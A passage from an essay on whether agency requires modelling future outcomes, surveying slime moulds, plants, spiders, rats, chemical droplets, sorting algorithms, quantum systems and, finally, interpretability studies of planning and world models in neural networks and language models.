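The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell with many nuclei that crawls about a centimetre an hour, seems to pick up rhythms. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) let pieces of it crawl along a narrow lane in warm, damp air. Three times, at regular intervals, they made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes, and the slime mould slowed down each time. They then left the air warm and damp. The 43 slime moulds treated this way slowed down again, on average, when the fourth dry spell would have come. The comparison group was 39 slime moulds that had not had the earlier dry spells.

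In 121 tests with dry spells an hour apart, 40% of the slime moulds never slowed down on schedule, while 30% did so once, 20% twice and 10% three times. Hours later, a single dry spell could set off the rhythm again. This looks like recall, but Saigusa and colleagues were unsure because they saw it only with the one-hour interval, not with 40 or 80 minutes.

Natural selection alone doesn't explain this result as well as it explains the sugars. Few things in nature recur every hour, and the slime mould responded to intervals from 30 to 90 minutes, so the individual must have picked up the rhythm. Saigusa and colleagues showed how it could do so without a model of the weather. They assumed that the cell contains many chemical cycles with different periods, which don't need to affect one another. Regular dry spells bring the cycles with a matching period into step, and they stay in step for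 a while after the dry spells end. The rhythm disappears when they drift apart, but another dry spell can line them up again. Pendulums of different lengths would do much the same, because regular pushes build up the swing of those with a matching rhythm, and they keep swinging after the pushes stop.

A simulation in *Cognition without neurons* (Bruna and Gyllingberg, 2025) suggests another simple mechanism. Each of its 48 connected nodes adjusts to keep its energy near a target. A node with too little energy strengthens its incoming connections and lowers its target, and a node with too much does the reverse. Bruna and Gyllingberg switched an input on and off for 500 steps and then left it off. At the next step, when the input would have come on, the pattern of activity had a correlation of 0.999 with earlier "on" patterns and 0.198 with "off" patterns. The effect lasted one step. Neither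 this network nor the pendulums can represent what would happen if the slime mould did something else, such as turning round, so neither has the model that premise 2 requires.

### Peas that gamble

In 2016 Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh reported that pea plants respond to risk. They split each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level, which stayed constant in one pot and fluctuated in the other. When the average was high, the plants grew more roots in the constant pot. When it was low, they grew more in the fluctuating pot. This resembles a sensible strategy, since an organism that can't survive on the average should take a chance on getting more.

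But a plant could do this without comparing the pots. Suppose each part of the root grows at a rate that depends only on the nutrients around it, as in these invented figures:

| | Nutrient level | Root growth |
|---|---|---|
| Poor soil | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 4 |
| Rich soil | 8, 9, 10 | 20, 23, 24 |

In poor soil, a constant nutrient level of 1 gives growth of 1, while switching between 0 and 2 gives average growth of 2. In rich soil, a constant level of 9 gives growth of 23, while switching between 8 and 10 gives average growth of 22. The plant favours the variable supply in poor soil and the constant supply in rich soil because its growth curve bends upwards at low nutrient levels and flattens out at high ones. Natural selection could have produced such a curve because it is advantageous, and the plant wouldn't need any information about its chances.

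The evidence that peas learn is also in dispute. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings could learn to use the breeze from a fan as a sign of where light would appear. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants and found no evidence of learning.

### The spider on the tower

A nervous system doesn't guarantee foresight, or even learning that researchers can reproduce. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports failed attempts to reproduce a classic finding from the 1950s, that flatworms can learn that one stimulus predicts another. In one attempt, researchers repeatedly paired weak ultraviolet light with electric shocks, but the 18 worms responded to the light no more often afterwards. The nematode *C. elegans* reportedly learns to dislike the smell of butanone after starving in its presence. Tasnim,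 Liu and Jose (2025) tested this in *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, and the worms' reactions ranged from strong avoidance to stronger attraction than before, for unidentified reasons.

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* do much better. They hunt other spiders, often taking long detours during which they can't see their prey. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species of *Portia* and its relatives. Each spider started on top of a tower from which it could see two boxes, one containing prey. The tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid, and a roundabout walkway led from the platform to each box. Once a spider had climbed down, it could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to walk past the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

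Inherited habits don't easily explain the spider's correct choice, because its ancestors never encountered the apparatus. Reward doesn't explain it either if the spider chooses correctly before ever reaching the prey. The spider must also remember something between the tower and the walkway, since it can see the information it needs only from the top.

*Portia* could still be remembering quite little when it sets off. Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew studied how the spiders look at possible routes beforehand. When one of two routes had a gap in it, the spiders came to look mostly along the complete one. They may follow a simple rule, such as looking along a surface until it ends and then turning back towards the prey. A spider following such a rule would find the route by eye, without imagining a walk along it, and would remember only where to head first.

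Even so, the spider would be choosing between routes by where they lead, before taking either. That meets premise 2 in a small way, although the model may last only a few minutes and cover only what the spider has just seen. A stronger test would be to show the spider both routes, let it learn in some other way that one had become impassable, and check whether it changed its choice.

### Rats at a fork

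Rats sometimes stop where a maze divides and look one way and then the other. Psychologists in the 1930s called this vicarious trial and error because they guessed that the rat was trying out the options in its head. Researchers can now test this by recording from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Many of its neurons are place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot, so researchers can use the pattern of firing to tell which spot the brain is representing.

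In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish found that when rats paused at a choice point, place cells in the hippocampus represented positions ahead of the animals, first along one branch and then the other. In 2020 Kenneth Kay, Loren Frank and colleagues reported that this activity can switch between representing two possible paths about every eighth of a second. Rats also pause less as a route becomes familiar, as one would expect if they deliberate at first and then form a habit.

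Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster tested whether such sequences point to where a rat is about to go. In their 2013 experiment, four rats searched for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells. Each day one well was "home", and the rats had to alternate between finding chocolate in an unpredictable well and returning home. Just before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from where it was to the home well. The sequences predicted the path the rat then took, even when it had never travelled from that starting point to that goal.

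In 2021, however, Anna Gillespie, Loren Frank and colleagues found that rapid sequences recorded from rats in a maze did not predict a rat's next choice. The sequences more often represented places where the rat had found food in the past or hadn't been for a while, which suggests that they help to preserve memories. But John Widloski and Foster reported in 2022 that when they moved barriers in an arena, the sequences soon followed paths around the barriers' new positions, which a store of old journeys would not produce by itself.

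The best evidence that rats' choices depend on a model comes from a task that Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody used in 2017. A rat chooses between two ports, A and B. Port A leads to a reward port on the left 80% of the time and to one on the right 20% of the time, and B does the reverse. Suppose the rat chooses A, ends up on the right and gets a reward there. A rat that acts from habit will choose A again because a reward followed that choice, whereas a rat that plans will switch to B because B is more likely to lead to the right. The rats mostly behaved like planners, but less so when the researchers temporarily silenced the hippocampus.

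Even this isn't conclusive, because Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that, after long training, an elaborate set of habits can imitate planning in tasks of this kind. But the experiments have different weaknesses. The rats in the arena took paths they had not practised, and silencing the hippocampus changed how the rats in the port task chose. In 2023 Chongxi Lai, Albert Lee and colleagues connected rats' place cells to a virtual world. The rats could move an object to a distant goal by producing the activity for that place, without walking there, so they can evidently call to mind places where they are not.

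Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar (2024) have explained why an animal might pause to imagine a path. They trained an artificial neural network that could either move through a maze or first spend time imagining a path. It learned to imagine paths when doing so was worth the delay, and these paths shared features with the sequences in rats.

Rats may meet the stricter sense of "counterfactual". In 2014 Adam Steiner and Redish let rats go round four feeding places with different waiting times, each announced by a tone. When a rat skipped a short wait and then met a long one at the next place, it tended to look back, and activity in parts of its brain resembled the pattern for the place it had skipped. Steiner and Redish called this regret. Regret goes beyond what premise 2 requires, since a rat could plan its next move without representing what it had missed.

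### Agents without foresight

If an agent must compare the outcomes of its possible actions, rats are very probably agents and *Portia* quite possibly is one. So are some birds. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues housed western scrub-jays so that they always got breakfast when they woke in one room and none when they woke in another. When the jays were unexpectedly given nuts to store one evening, they put more in the room without breakfast. Unlike the squirrels, they adjusted their storing to what they had learned about the next morning.

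No experiment has shown anything similar in a bacterium, a slime mould or a plant. Most living things are single cells, so most have no demonstrated agency on the strict criterion. This conflicts with Bach's own claim, in his conversation with Fields and Levin, that cells are "controllers for future states" and are agents because they model future paths. *E. coli* affects its future states when it prepares for maltose, but the experiments give no reason to think that it models paths.

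Bach could fairly reply that nobody has looked properly. Experiments on cells rarely include the tests that psychologists use on rats, and in research on *Stentor*, a badly chosen species discredited a real ability for decades. But that reply would leave the agency of cells an open question, whereas Bach presents it as a fact.

He could also say that the model belongs to the lineage, not the single cell. Millions of generations of *E. coli* have in a sense recorded that maltose follows lactose. But natural selection doesn't compare futures in advance. Bacteria with different responses all have to live, and those with worse responses leave fewer descendants. In Dennett's terms, they are Darwinian creatures. When the maltose stopped coming, the population went on making useless proteins for generations. A lineage that adapts only through its members' failures plans even less well than a rat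 that learns by trial and error.

A third reply would lower the standard for having a model. Chris Fields, a physicist in the same conversation, suggests that any organism tests a prediction when it acts and the result is good or bad for it, because some model must have selected the action. On this reading every cell has a model, but so does the timer, because somebody selected its setting and the result may be good or bad. Bach needs a standard that cells meet and timers don't, and anticipation alone doesn't provide one.

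People who think that all living things are agents can accept all these findings. Fulda assumes that biological agency doesn't require mental capacities, and he counts *Stentor*'s sequence of responses as agency because the cell has several ways to escape a disturbance and switches between them. He also counts white blood cells' pursuit of bacteria as agency. It doesn't matter to him whether a random process like a coin toss determines when *Stentor* lets go, because he asks what the behaviour achieves, not how the cell produces it. Supporters of the organisational account can also point out that a cell has to avoid harm to survive, whether or not it can foresee that harm.

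The same experiments, however, are not evidence that cells look ahead. *The cognitive cell*, for example, describes the response of *E. coli* to warmth as prediction. The word is accurate in the sense that the response comes before the need, but it can wrongly suggest that the bacterium has considered what would happen otherwise. Corcoran and colleagues avoid this confusion by calling bacteria agents while reserving cognition for organisms that can detach themselves from the present. On the evidence so far, some animals with brains have that ability, but nobody knows how small a brain can support it.

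## Droplets, storms, collectives and quantum systems

Besides organisms and machines, Bach and colleagues discussed particles, storms and oil droplets as possible agents. Bach doubts that anything at the lowest level of physics is intelligent. He compares particles to the vortices that form, without any intelligence, when someone moves a hand through bathwater. Most ripples soon fade, but a vortex lasts for a while because the same pattern keeps circling in the same small volume of water. In his view, intelligence can arise only where lasting particles combine into structures that have several stable states and can exploit differences in entropy, as living things do.

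Bach was more open-minded about very large systems. He said the cell is probably the smallest agent, but it is so complicated that a storm system on Jupiter might "wake up into general intelligence" before the first cell formed. Such a storm would be an exception to premise 4, which limits universal computation in nature to cells and what cells make. Bach didn't claim that any such storm exists, so premise 4 could still be true, but as a description of what has happened to arise in nature rather than a limit set by physics.

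Fields agreed that planning for the future takes some complexity, but he wouldn't say at what scale that complexity first appears. A particle looks simple at the resolution of our instruments, but physicists' calculations of what happens at its own scale are very complicated. He found it hard to think about whether things at that scale could interact as agents do, and no existing technology could detect it if they did. He had the same worry about very large systems. These limits on our evidence are a reason to be less certain that particles aren't agents, but not a reason to believe that they are.

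### How to test a storm

Levin asked what Bach would look for in Jupiter's Great Red Spot. Bach answered that the time scales would make the exercise almost pointless, but that researchers could in principle simulate the storm over a very long period and compare its behaviour with that of a system that merely optimises energy. The storm would count as an agent if they could explain the difference only by assuming that it had a memory and made models of the future.

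Later in the conversation, Bach described a different version of the test, in which researchers would simulate a system from first principles and see how their observations departed from the simulation. This version has a serious flaw, because a complete physical simulation of a rat would include the rat's brain. The simulated rat would remember and plan just as the real one does, so there would be no departure to find. Any departure would show only that the simulation had left something out. Storms are also chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting conditions grow until the simulation and the storm disagree, whether or not the storm has a mind.

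The first version avoids these problems because it compares two explanations of the same behaviour, one with a model of the future and one without. Orseau and his co-authors made a similar comparison between agents and devices. The result depends on how good the simpler explanation is, since a poor account of how storms use energy would make any storm seem to have a model of the future.

Memory would be fairly easy to find in a storm. Astronomers have watched the Great Red Spot since at least the 1830s, and the winds in any long-lived storm depend partly on what it has run into before. A model of the future would be much harder to establish. If a storm always drifted north before colliding with another storm, the other storm's winds might be pushing it. Stronger evidence would be a storm that ran into an obstacle once and afterwards changed course before any wind or pressure from the obstacle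 could reach it. Researchers could then move the obstacle in the simulation, as they move barriers for rats, and check whether the storm took a suitable new route the first time.

### Droplets in mazes

Levin, a developmental biologist, pointed to smaller systems that researchers can experiment on. He described droplets of about three chemicals that move around a maze and join into larger structures. The scientist who made them told him that the chemicals were basically the first ones taken off the shelf. Levin suspects that such behaviour is common in simple matter.

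Popular Science's *Droplet Of Oil Navigates a Maze As Well As a Lab Rat* describes an experiment at Northwestern University in which researchers filled a maze with an alkaline solution and put an acidic compound at the end. The compound spread through the maze, and the resulting gradient in acidity pulled an oil droplet through it.

An idealised maze shows why this works. Suppose the acid has a concentration of 100 at the exit and 0 at the entrance, and two routes connect them, one 10 centimetres long and the other 20. Once the concentration rises evenly toward the exit along each route, it rises by 10 per centimetre on the short route and by 5 on the long one. A dead end branching off the short route 4 centimetres from the exit has a concentration of 60 all the way along, because no acid flows through it. A droplet that moves up the steepest slope will therefore take the short route and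 pass the dead end, and it needs to respond only to the liquid around it. Adamatzky (2017), in *Maze solvers demystified and some other thoughts*, argues that most physical maze solvers follow either such a gradient or the path of least resistance for a fluid or an electric current.

*Chemotaxis and auto-chemotaxis of self-propelling artificial droplet swimmers* (2016) studied oil droplets that propel themselves through a soapy solution. The oil slowly dissolves, which makes the surface tension uneven, and the resulting flows push the droplet along. The droplets move towards fresh solution, so a gradient can guide them through a maze. They also tend to avoid the used solution in their own trails.

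Levin mentioned a system of this second kind, which keeps releasing something that repels it. If it enters a dead end, the repellent builds up until it drives the system out. A simplified droplet on a row of squares behaves the same way. At each step it adds one unit of repellent to its square and then moves to the neighbouring square with less. In a dead end three squares long, it moves to the end, because the squares ahead are clean, and then has to turn back. It may return to the last square once, if the amounts on either side are equal, but after that there is more repellent on the dead-end side, so it leaves.

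Fields had just suggested looking for a system's ability to act on its environment for its own future benefit, and the repellent does benefit the droplet later. The droplet's memory is outside its body, in the liquid. But the droplet doesn't compare leaving with staying, and nothing in it or in the liquid represents where an untried passage leads, so it is not an agent on Bach's criterion. It isn't an agent on the organisational account either, because its motion uses up the oil it is made of without replacing any.

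### Agency by degrees

Levin thinks that agency varies along a continuum and that questions about where it starts are mostly misguided. *Against Mind-blindness* (Levin, 2025) compares the study of minds with physics before the theory of electromagnetism, when lightning, magnets and light seemed fundamentally different. Levin treats a claim that something has agency as a claim about which tools will work on it. Some systems change only if someone rewires them, while others respond to a new setpoint, to rewards and punishments, or to friendship and conversation. He calls this range the axis of persuadability.

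Such claims are relative to an observer, but other people can test them. If an engineer tries to train a clock with rewards, others can see that it doesn't work. Levin therefore objects equally to the claim that every rock contains a spirit and the claim that a chemical reaction definitely has no mind, because he thinks neither can be known without experiments.

Development makes this position attractive. Every person was once a single cell, and nobody has found a moment on the way to adulthood when agency suddenly appears. Levin also describes an experiment in which surgeons graft an amphibian's tail onto its side. The tail slowly turns into a limb, and the cells at its tip become fingers, even though they are still where tail-tip cells belong. He explains this as the body correcting a difference between its present shape and a target shape. The explanation is useful because it prompts biologists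 to investigate where the target is stored and how to change it. Levin looks for it in the electrical signals that cells exchange.

If Levin is right, the features that people associate with agency do not all appear at the same point on the scale. Bach could accept that, because the ability to compare untried actions could still begin at a particular point, just as water boils at a particular temperature even though temperature varies by degrees. A body that regrows a limb reaches the same result from many starting points, but a controller with a setpoint can achieve that kind of success without comparing futures.

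### Delayed gratification in a row of numbers

One of Levin's more surprising examples is a computer program that sorts numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, used sorting as a simple model of how cells arrange themselves along a developing body. Normally one program controls the whole row, but in their version each number is a "cell" that applies the rules itself to determine when it swaps places. They also included faulty "Frozen Cells" that did not move as they should. Two of the three sorting methods needed fewer steps when each cell applied the rules itself, if checking a neighbour counts as a step.

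They then looked for delayed gratification, which means temporarily moving further from a goal to get round an obstacle. They tracked a score for how well sorted the row was, found where it fell and then rose again, and divided the rise by the fall. For example, if the score dropped from 70% to 64% and then climbed to 76%, the result would be 12/6 = 2. The amount of delayed gratification depended on the number of Frozen Cells. Nobody had programmed the cells to go round obstacles or to check whether their moves had worked.

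A short row shows how much depends on the choice of score. Suppose the cells start as 2 4 1 3, and neighbours swap whenever the larger number is on the left. We can score the row by counting how many of its three neighbouring pairs are in the right order, or by counting all the pairs in the wrong order, including those that aren't neighbours.

| Row | Neighbouring pairs in the right order | All pairs in the wrong order |
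|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 3 | 0 |

The row's first score gets worse before it gets better, giving a delayed gratification of 2/1 = 2, while its second score improves at every step. The second score can never get worse under this rule, however many cells are frozen, because swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order by exactly one. Whether the row goes through a setback therefore depends partly on how an observer measures its progress.

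Levin could fairly reply that observers always choose a description, and that the link with Frozen Cells is a real regularity that nobody had noticed in these much-studied algorithms. But neither point shows that the cells have a goal for which they accept a loss. A drop in the first score doesn't matter to the numbers in the way that giving up a piece of food to reach a larger one matters to a rat. Fields made a similar point when he told Levin that the environment of these algorithms "is us".

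Biologists have had a similar argument about organisms. In *Biological agency*, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue that the idea of organisms as agents is theoretically unsound and has no empirical support, at least when its supporters claim that mechanisms and natural selection can't explain agency. *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, on the science writer Philip Ball's website, replies that agency, like photosynthesis, is something to be explained, not an explanation that competes with mechanisms. By that standard, Levin's talk of targets is useful for the grafted tail, where it suggests new experiments, but less useful for the sorted numbers, because the algorithm's rules already predict every swap.

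### Groups, and natural selection

States and firms are easier cases. They can compare budgets, forecasts and war plans before acting, because their members can draw these up and record them. A group's model can also differ from its members' models. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss cases like the following in *Group Agency* (2011). Three directors will build a factory only if demand will grow and the loan is affordable. One believes both, one believes only that demand will grow, and one believes only that the loan is affordable. If they vote on each question separately, both pass by two votes to one, and the firm builds on a pair of beliefs that only one director holds.

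Such groups meet premise 2, and they are consistent with premise 4 because their members are made of cells. But a group can make good choices without a model. Ants that find a short route to food return sooner than ants on a long one, so the short route gathers scent faster and attracts more ants. The colony ends up on the shorter route even though neither the colony nor any ant has compared the two.

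Natural selection can also produce good results. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha is much more sceptical of treating natural selection as an agent than of treating an organism as one. People treat selection as an agent when they write that Mother Nature chose a trait. But selection can't favour a change for what it will make possible later. Suppose two mutations each reduce an animal's number of offspring by 10%, but together raise it by 20%. A breeder who knew this would accept the temporary loss. Natural selection tends to remove each mutation before the other turns up, so the combination spreads only if both happen to occur in the same line of descent in time.

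*What Kind of World Supports Darwinian Evolution* (2026) describes evolution as the copying and filtering of records, and agrees that this isn't deliberation. Evolution therefore needs information that can be copied, as deliberation does, and this requirement is hard to meet at the level of quantum physics.

### Why a purely quantum agent would fail

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set three conditions for agency. An agent has to build a model of its world, work out from that model where each available action would probably lead, and dependably carry out whichever one has the highest expected utility. One of their examples is a person deciding whether to walk to campus. If getting wet is worth −10, exercise is worth +5 and the chance of rain is 0.8, then walking is worth

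0.8 × (−10 + 5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3,

and the person should take the bus if it is worth more than that. These conditions are close to Bach's premises 1 and 2, but they don't mention universal computation.

Adlam and her co-authors ask whether a purely quantum system could meet the conditions for agency. The simplest quantum system is a qubit, which can be in the state |0⟩, in the state |1⟩, or in a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² and |β|² are the probabilities that a measurement would find 0 or 1. The states |0⟩ and |1⟩ form a basis, but the same qubit has many others. Large objects constantly interact with their surroundings, which makes one basis special, usually one in which things have fairly definite positions. This process is called decoherence. A purely quantum system, in the paper's sense, undergoes neither decoherence nor the collapse that a measurement is often supposed to cause,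 so it has no special basis.

No quantum operation can perfectly copy an unknown state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. A machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly would turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. Two copies of the original state would instead be α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩, which equals the machine's output only if α or β is zero.

The theorem obstructs the first condition because an agent has to copy information from its surroundings to build a model. A quantum agent could instead swap an unknown state into its memory, but this removes the state from the surroundings, so the model would be out of date.

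The second condition requires more copies, one for each action that the agent considers. An ordinary computer does this so easily that nobody notices. The circuit that planned for the delayed heater tried eight plans in turn, and looked up the temperature of the room each time. A quantum agent that used its only copy to work out the result of one action would have to undo the calculation before trying another, and this would erase the result. It can't solve the problem by trying two actions in superposition, either. If the actions U₀ and U₁ turn the state |ψ⟩ into |x⟩ and |y⟩, the equal superposition is

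(|x⟩ + |y⟩)/√2,

which is the same state whichever action produced |x⟩. The agent couldn't tell which action had the better result.

Imperfect copies are possible. Physicists measure their quality by fidelity, the probability that a copy would pass a test for being the original. If a machine makes M equally good copies from one unknown qubit, the best possible fidelity is

(2M + 1)/(3M).

This gives a fidelity of 0.83 for two copies, 0.78 for three and 0.70 for ten, and it falls towards 0.67 as the number grows. A qubit in a random state would have an average fidelity of 0.5. The agent's models therefore become less accurate as it considers more actions.

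### Comparing the results

Adlam and her co-authors then give the agent an unrealistic advantage, a world full of copies of the same unknown state. The agent can meet the first two conditions by collecting copies. They argue that it still fails the third, because quantum operations are linear. A linear operation acts on each part of a superposition separately and adds up the results, so its response to |0⟩ and |1⟩ determines its response to every superposition of them.

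Suppose the agent wants to turn a qubit in an unknown state into |0⟩, and can either leave it alone or flip it, which exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩. It tries each action on a separate copy, and the two results control what it does to a third copy. If the unknown state is |1⟩, leaving it alone gives |1⟩ and flipping it gives |0⟩, so the agent flips the third copy and succeeds every time.

Now suppose the state is √(3/4)|0⟩ + √(1/4)|1⟩. Leaving it alone is clearly the better choice, since it gives a fidelity of 0.75 to the target. But the two test results are superpositions, and so is the verdict on which choice is better.

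| Test results (left alone, flipped) | Weight | What happens to the third copy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 9/16 | Left alone | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 1/16 | Flipped | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 or 1, 1 | 6/16 | A superposition of both actions | 0.50 |

The overall fidelity is 0.625, so the agent would have done better to leave the qubit alone without deliberating. In Ziua News' *Poate conștiința să fie cuantică* (2026), Adlam describes the result as a strange superposition of all the options, weighted towards the better ones. The agent never carries out only the best option.

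Adlam and her co-authors tested four circuits of this kind on 26 states. The average fidelity was about two-thirds, compared with one-half for a random state. One circuit, which tested only one action and automatically used the other if the test failed, did as well as the circuit that tested both. The team acknowledges that better circuits may exist.

Better circuits exist if copies are plentiful. The agent could test each action on ten copies, count the |0⟩s, and choose whichever action gives more, leaving the qubit alone if the counts are equal. Quantum gates can do this counting without any measurement. For the state above, 99.6% of the weight would then fall on leaving the qubit alone, and the fidelity would be 0.748, almost as high as the best action can achieve. Linearity rules out a perfect chooser, but not one that errs less often than people do. Adlam and her co-authors could reply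 that a small part of the superposition still contains the wrong action, so the agent hasn't chosen a single action, and that no real environment supplies 21 identical copies of everything. The second reply is stronger, and it depends on no-cloning, not on linearity.

### What universality leaves out

These obstacles all disappear if the agent knows a basis to which the states around it belong. It can then copy those states perfectly, and it can choose perfectly as long as its actions also keep to that basis. Everyday agents are in this position because decoherence has selected a basis for them. The result is therefore compatible with the many-worlds interpretation, in which everything obeys quantum mechanics without collapse, because people in such a universe would still live among decohered objects.

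It does give another reason why universal computation isn't enough for agency. A universal quantum computer can carry out any quantum computation to any desired accuracy, including anything an ordinary computer can do. It could run the planner for the delayed heater if its inputs arrived in a known basis, but no program would let it make the copies it needs of unknown quantum states. With such inputs, it could still have a target, unlike Rule 110 or an idle laptop, but it would lack usable records of its surroundings.

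Bach can accept this, and he and Fields made a similar point in their conversation. Bach said that superpositions are "not very actionable" and that an observer with memories needs a classical model of itself. Fields added that action is a classical notion, because acting means doing one thing and not another.

The result is a bigger problem for theories that place the mind in quantum processes. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff propose that consciousness arises from quantum events in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. Adlam and colleagues argue that if deliberation also happens there, the theory faces a dilemma. If the information the quantum system receives is in an unknown basis, the system can't copy it in order to deliberate. If the basis is known, an ordinary computation would do the same job. Supporters could say that deliberation is classical and only consciousness is quantum,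 but they would then have to explain how the two interact.

Other physicists take a different view of what counts as an agent. In 2024, Noah Lupu-Gladstein and colleagues saw no reason in principle to rule out fully quantum agents, though they studied only how such agents might sense the world, not how they would decide. *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (2026) uses a much looser definition from a standard AI textbook, in which an agent is anything that can be seen as perceiving its environment and acting on it. The paper's three toy agents use their observations in different ways, and it doesn't claim they are equivalent to human observers.

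*QBism, Polishing Some Points* (2025) holds that someone can call a system a person and also assign it a pure quantum state. In QBism, a quantum state expresses the expectations of whoever assigns it, so a pure state needn't mean that the person has no records she can copy. The position therefore doesn't contradict Adlam and her co-authors, whose claim is about a physical system without decoherence. *What Kind of World Supports Darwinian Evolution* accepts their argument and adds that, without records that can be copied, heredity would face the same difficulty as deliberation.

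### Four electrons

In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) would count far smaller systems as agents. They define an agent as an information-processing system whose model of its surroundings affects its later interactions with them. The model can be as simple as sorting incoming information into categories. A system with no parts can't do this because it has no internal structure in which to organise information, but they suggest that a system of four electrons could.

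They even allow that a single electron might qualify if it could categorise its surroundings using its position and spin. Elsewhere they say an elementary particle can't be an agent because it has no parts. They reconcile these claims by making agency depend on how someone describes the system. An atom can be an agent if we treat it as a collection of particles, but not if we treat it as a single thing. Similarly, an ant can be an agent at one scale, and the anthill can be an agent at another.

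Barzegar and his co-authors reject the physicist Carlo Rovelli's proposal to count every interacting system as an agent, because "agency" would then mean no more than interaction. They rank agents by complexity. The simplest agents categorise their inputs. Agents at the next level have internal feedback, and those above them respond to a new input by consulting stored patterns. The most complex agents construct situations that have not occurred and use them to predict what would happen. Only these agents have the kind of model that Premise 2 requires.

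They expect critics to call their account too minimal, and reply that a naturalistic account of agency has to start without intentions and mental states, which can be added at higher levels. This reply supports the hierarchy, but not the claim that four electrons belong in it. Their definition requires a system to use its model in later interactions, but they don't say what the four electrons would categorise or how the result would affect what the electrons did next. If the electrons only repel one another and respond to nearby charges, it is hard to see what the word "model" adds to the equations for their motion.

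The account is nevertheless compatible with the no-cloning argument. Adlam and her co-authors point out that a system needs copies only to compare several actions, so even a purely quantum system could make a single calculation and act on the result. If someone could show how four electrons use a model, the electrons might therefore be agents in the minimal sense, even though they could not deliberate.

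## Whether AI systems meet the criteria

Bach's argument allows for artificial agents, because cells make people, who build computers. Most systems that companies now sell as AI agents rely on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict the next token of existing text, then train it further by rewarding the answers and finished tasks they prefer.

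On its own, the network only continues text. Developers turn it into an agent, in the commercial sense, by giving it a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and running it in a loop. A program carries out the commands the network writes, adds the results to the text and lets the network continue. The whole system may meet a criterion that the network alone fails.

### Maps inside the network

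*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses "world model" broadly, for any learned representation of how an environment is arranged or changes that helps with prediction or decisions. A network that only predicts sequences can have a world model by this definition. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on millions of Othello games, written as lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. They then trained a probe, a small separate model, to identify the contents of each square from the network's internal activity, and it got fewer than 2% of the squares wrong. When they altered the activity to match a board with one disc flipped, the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board.

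A study of a chess network helps with the puzzle about AlphaGo, which plays well even with its search turned off. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without its search. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity on the squares of those future moves also made the network choose its current move less well. A policy network can therefore look ahead internally, at least in some positions.

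But accurate predictions don't guarantee an accurate model. Also in 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi journeys in New York. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from these proposals contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets. Closing 1% of the streets cut one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Networks trained on random journeys formed better maps, probably because they had seen what follows from bad turns as well as good ones.

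In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues ran a similar test on planetary orbits. Their network predicted the orbits very accurately, but when they trained it further to output the force on each planet, the forces didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. The law that best fitted its outputs made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb for continuing orbits.

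These small networks were trained on one kind of data, whereas a large language model has also processed atlases and physics textbooks, so the results don't set a limit on today's systems. But they make it risky to infer a coherent model from good predictions alone. Closing streets tests for such a model in a network, as moving barriers does in rats.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, but it could still select a later word in advance. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the end of the first line restricts the end of the second. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". They found that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. The model normally ended that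 line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in three families of openly available models. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the model's activity at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average. The probes did far better at this than at predicting a token eight places ahead in ordinary text, where they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The largest model in each family held clear information about the coming rhyme.

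Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used it. They ran each model on two first lines with different rhymes and copied the activity at the line break from one run into the other. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then rhymed with the first line from the other run up to 63% of the time, but they tested only five pairs of prompts, and the figure varied from 40% to 90% across them. Five attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another, accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying the activity at the line break had almost no effect, and the rhyme changed only when they altered the activity at the last word of the first line.

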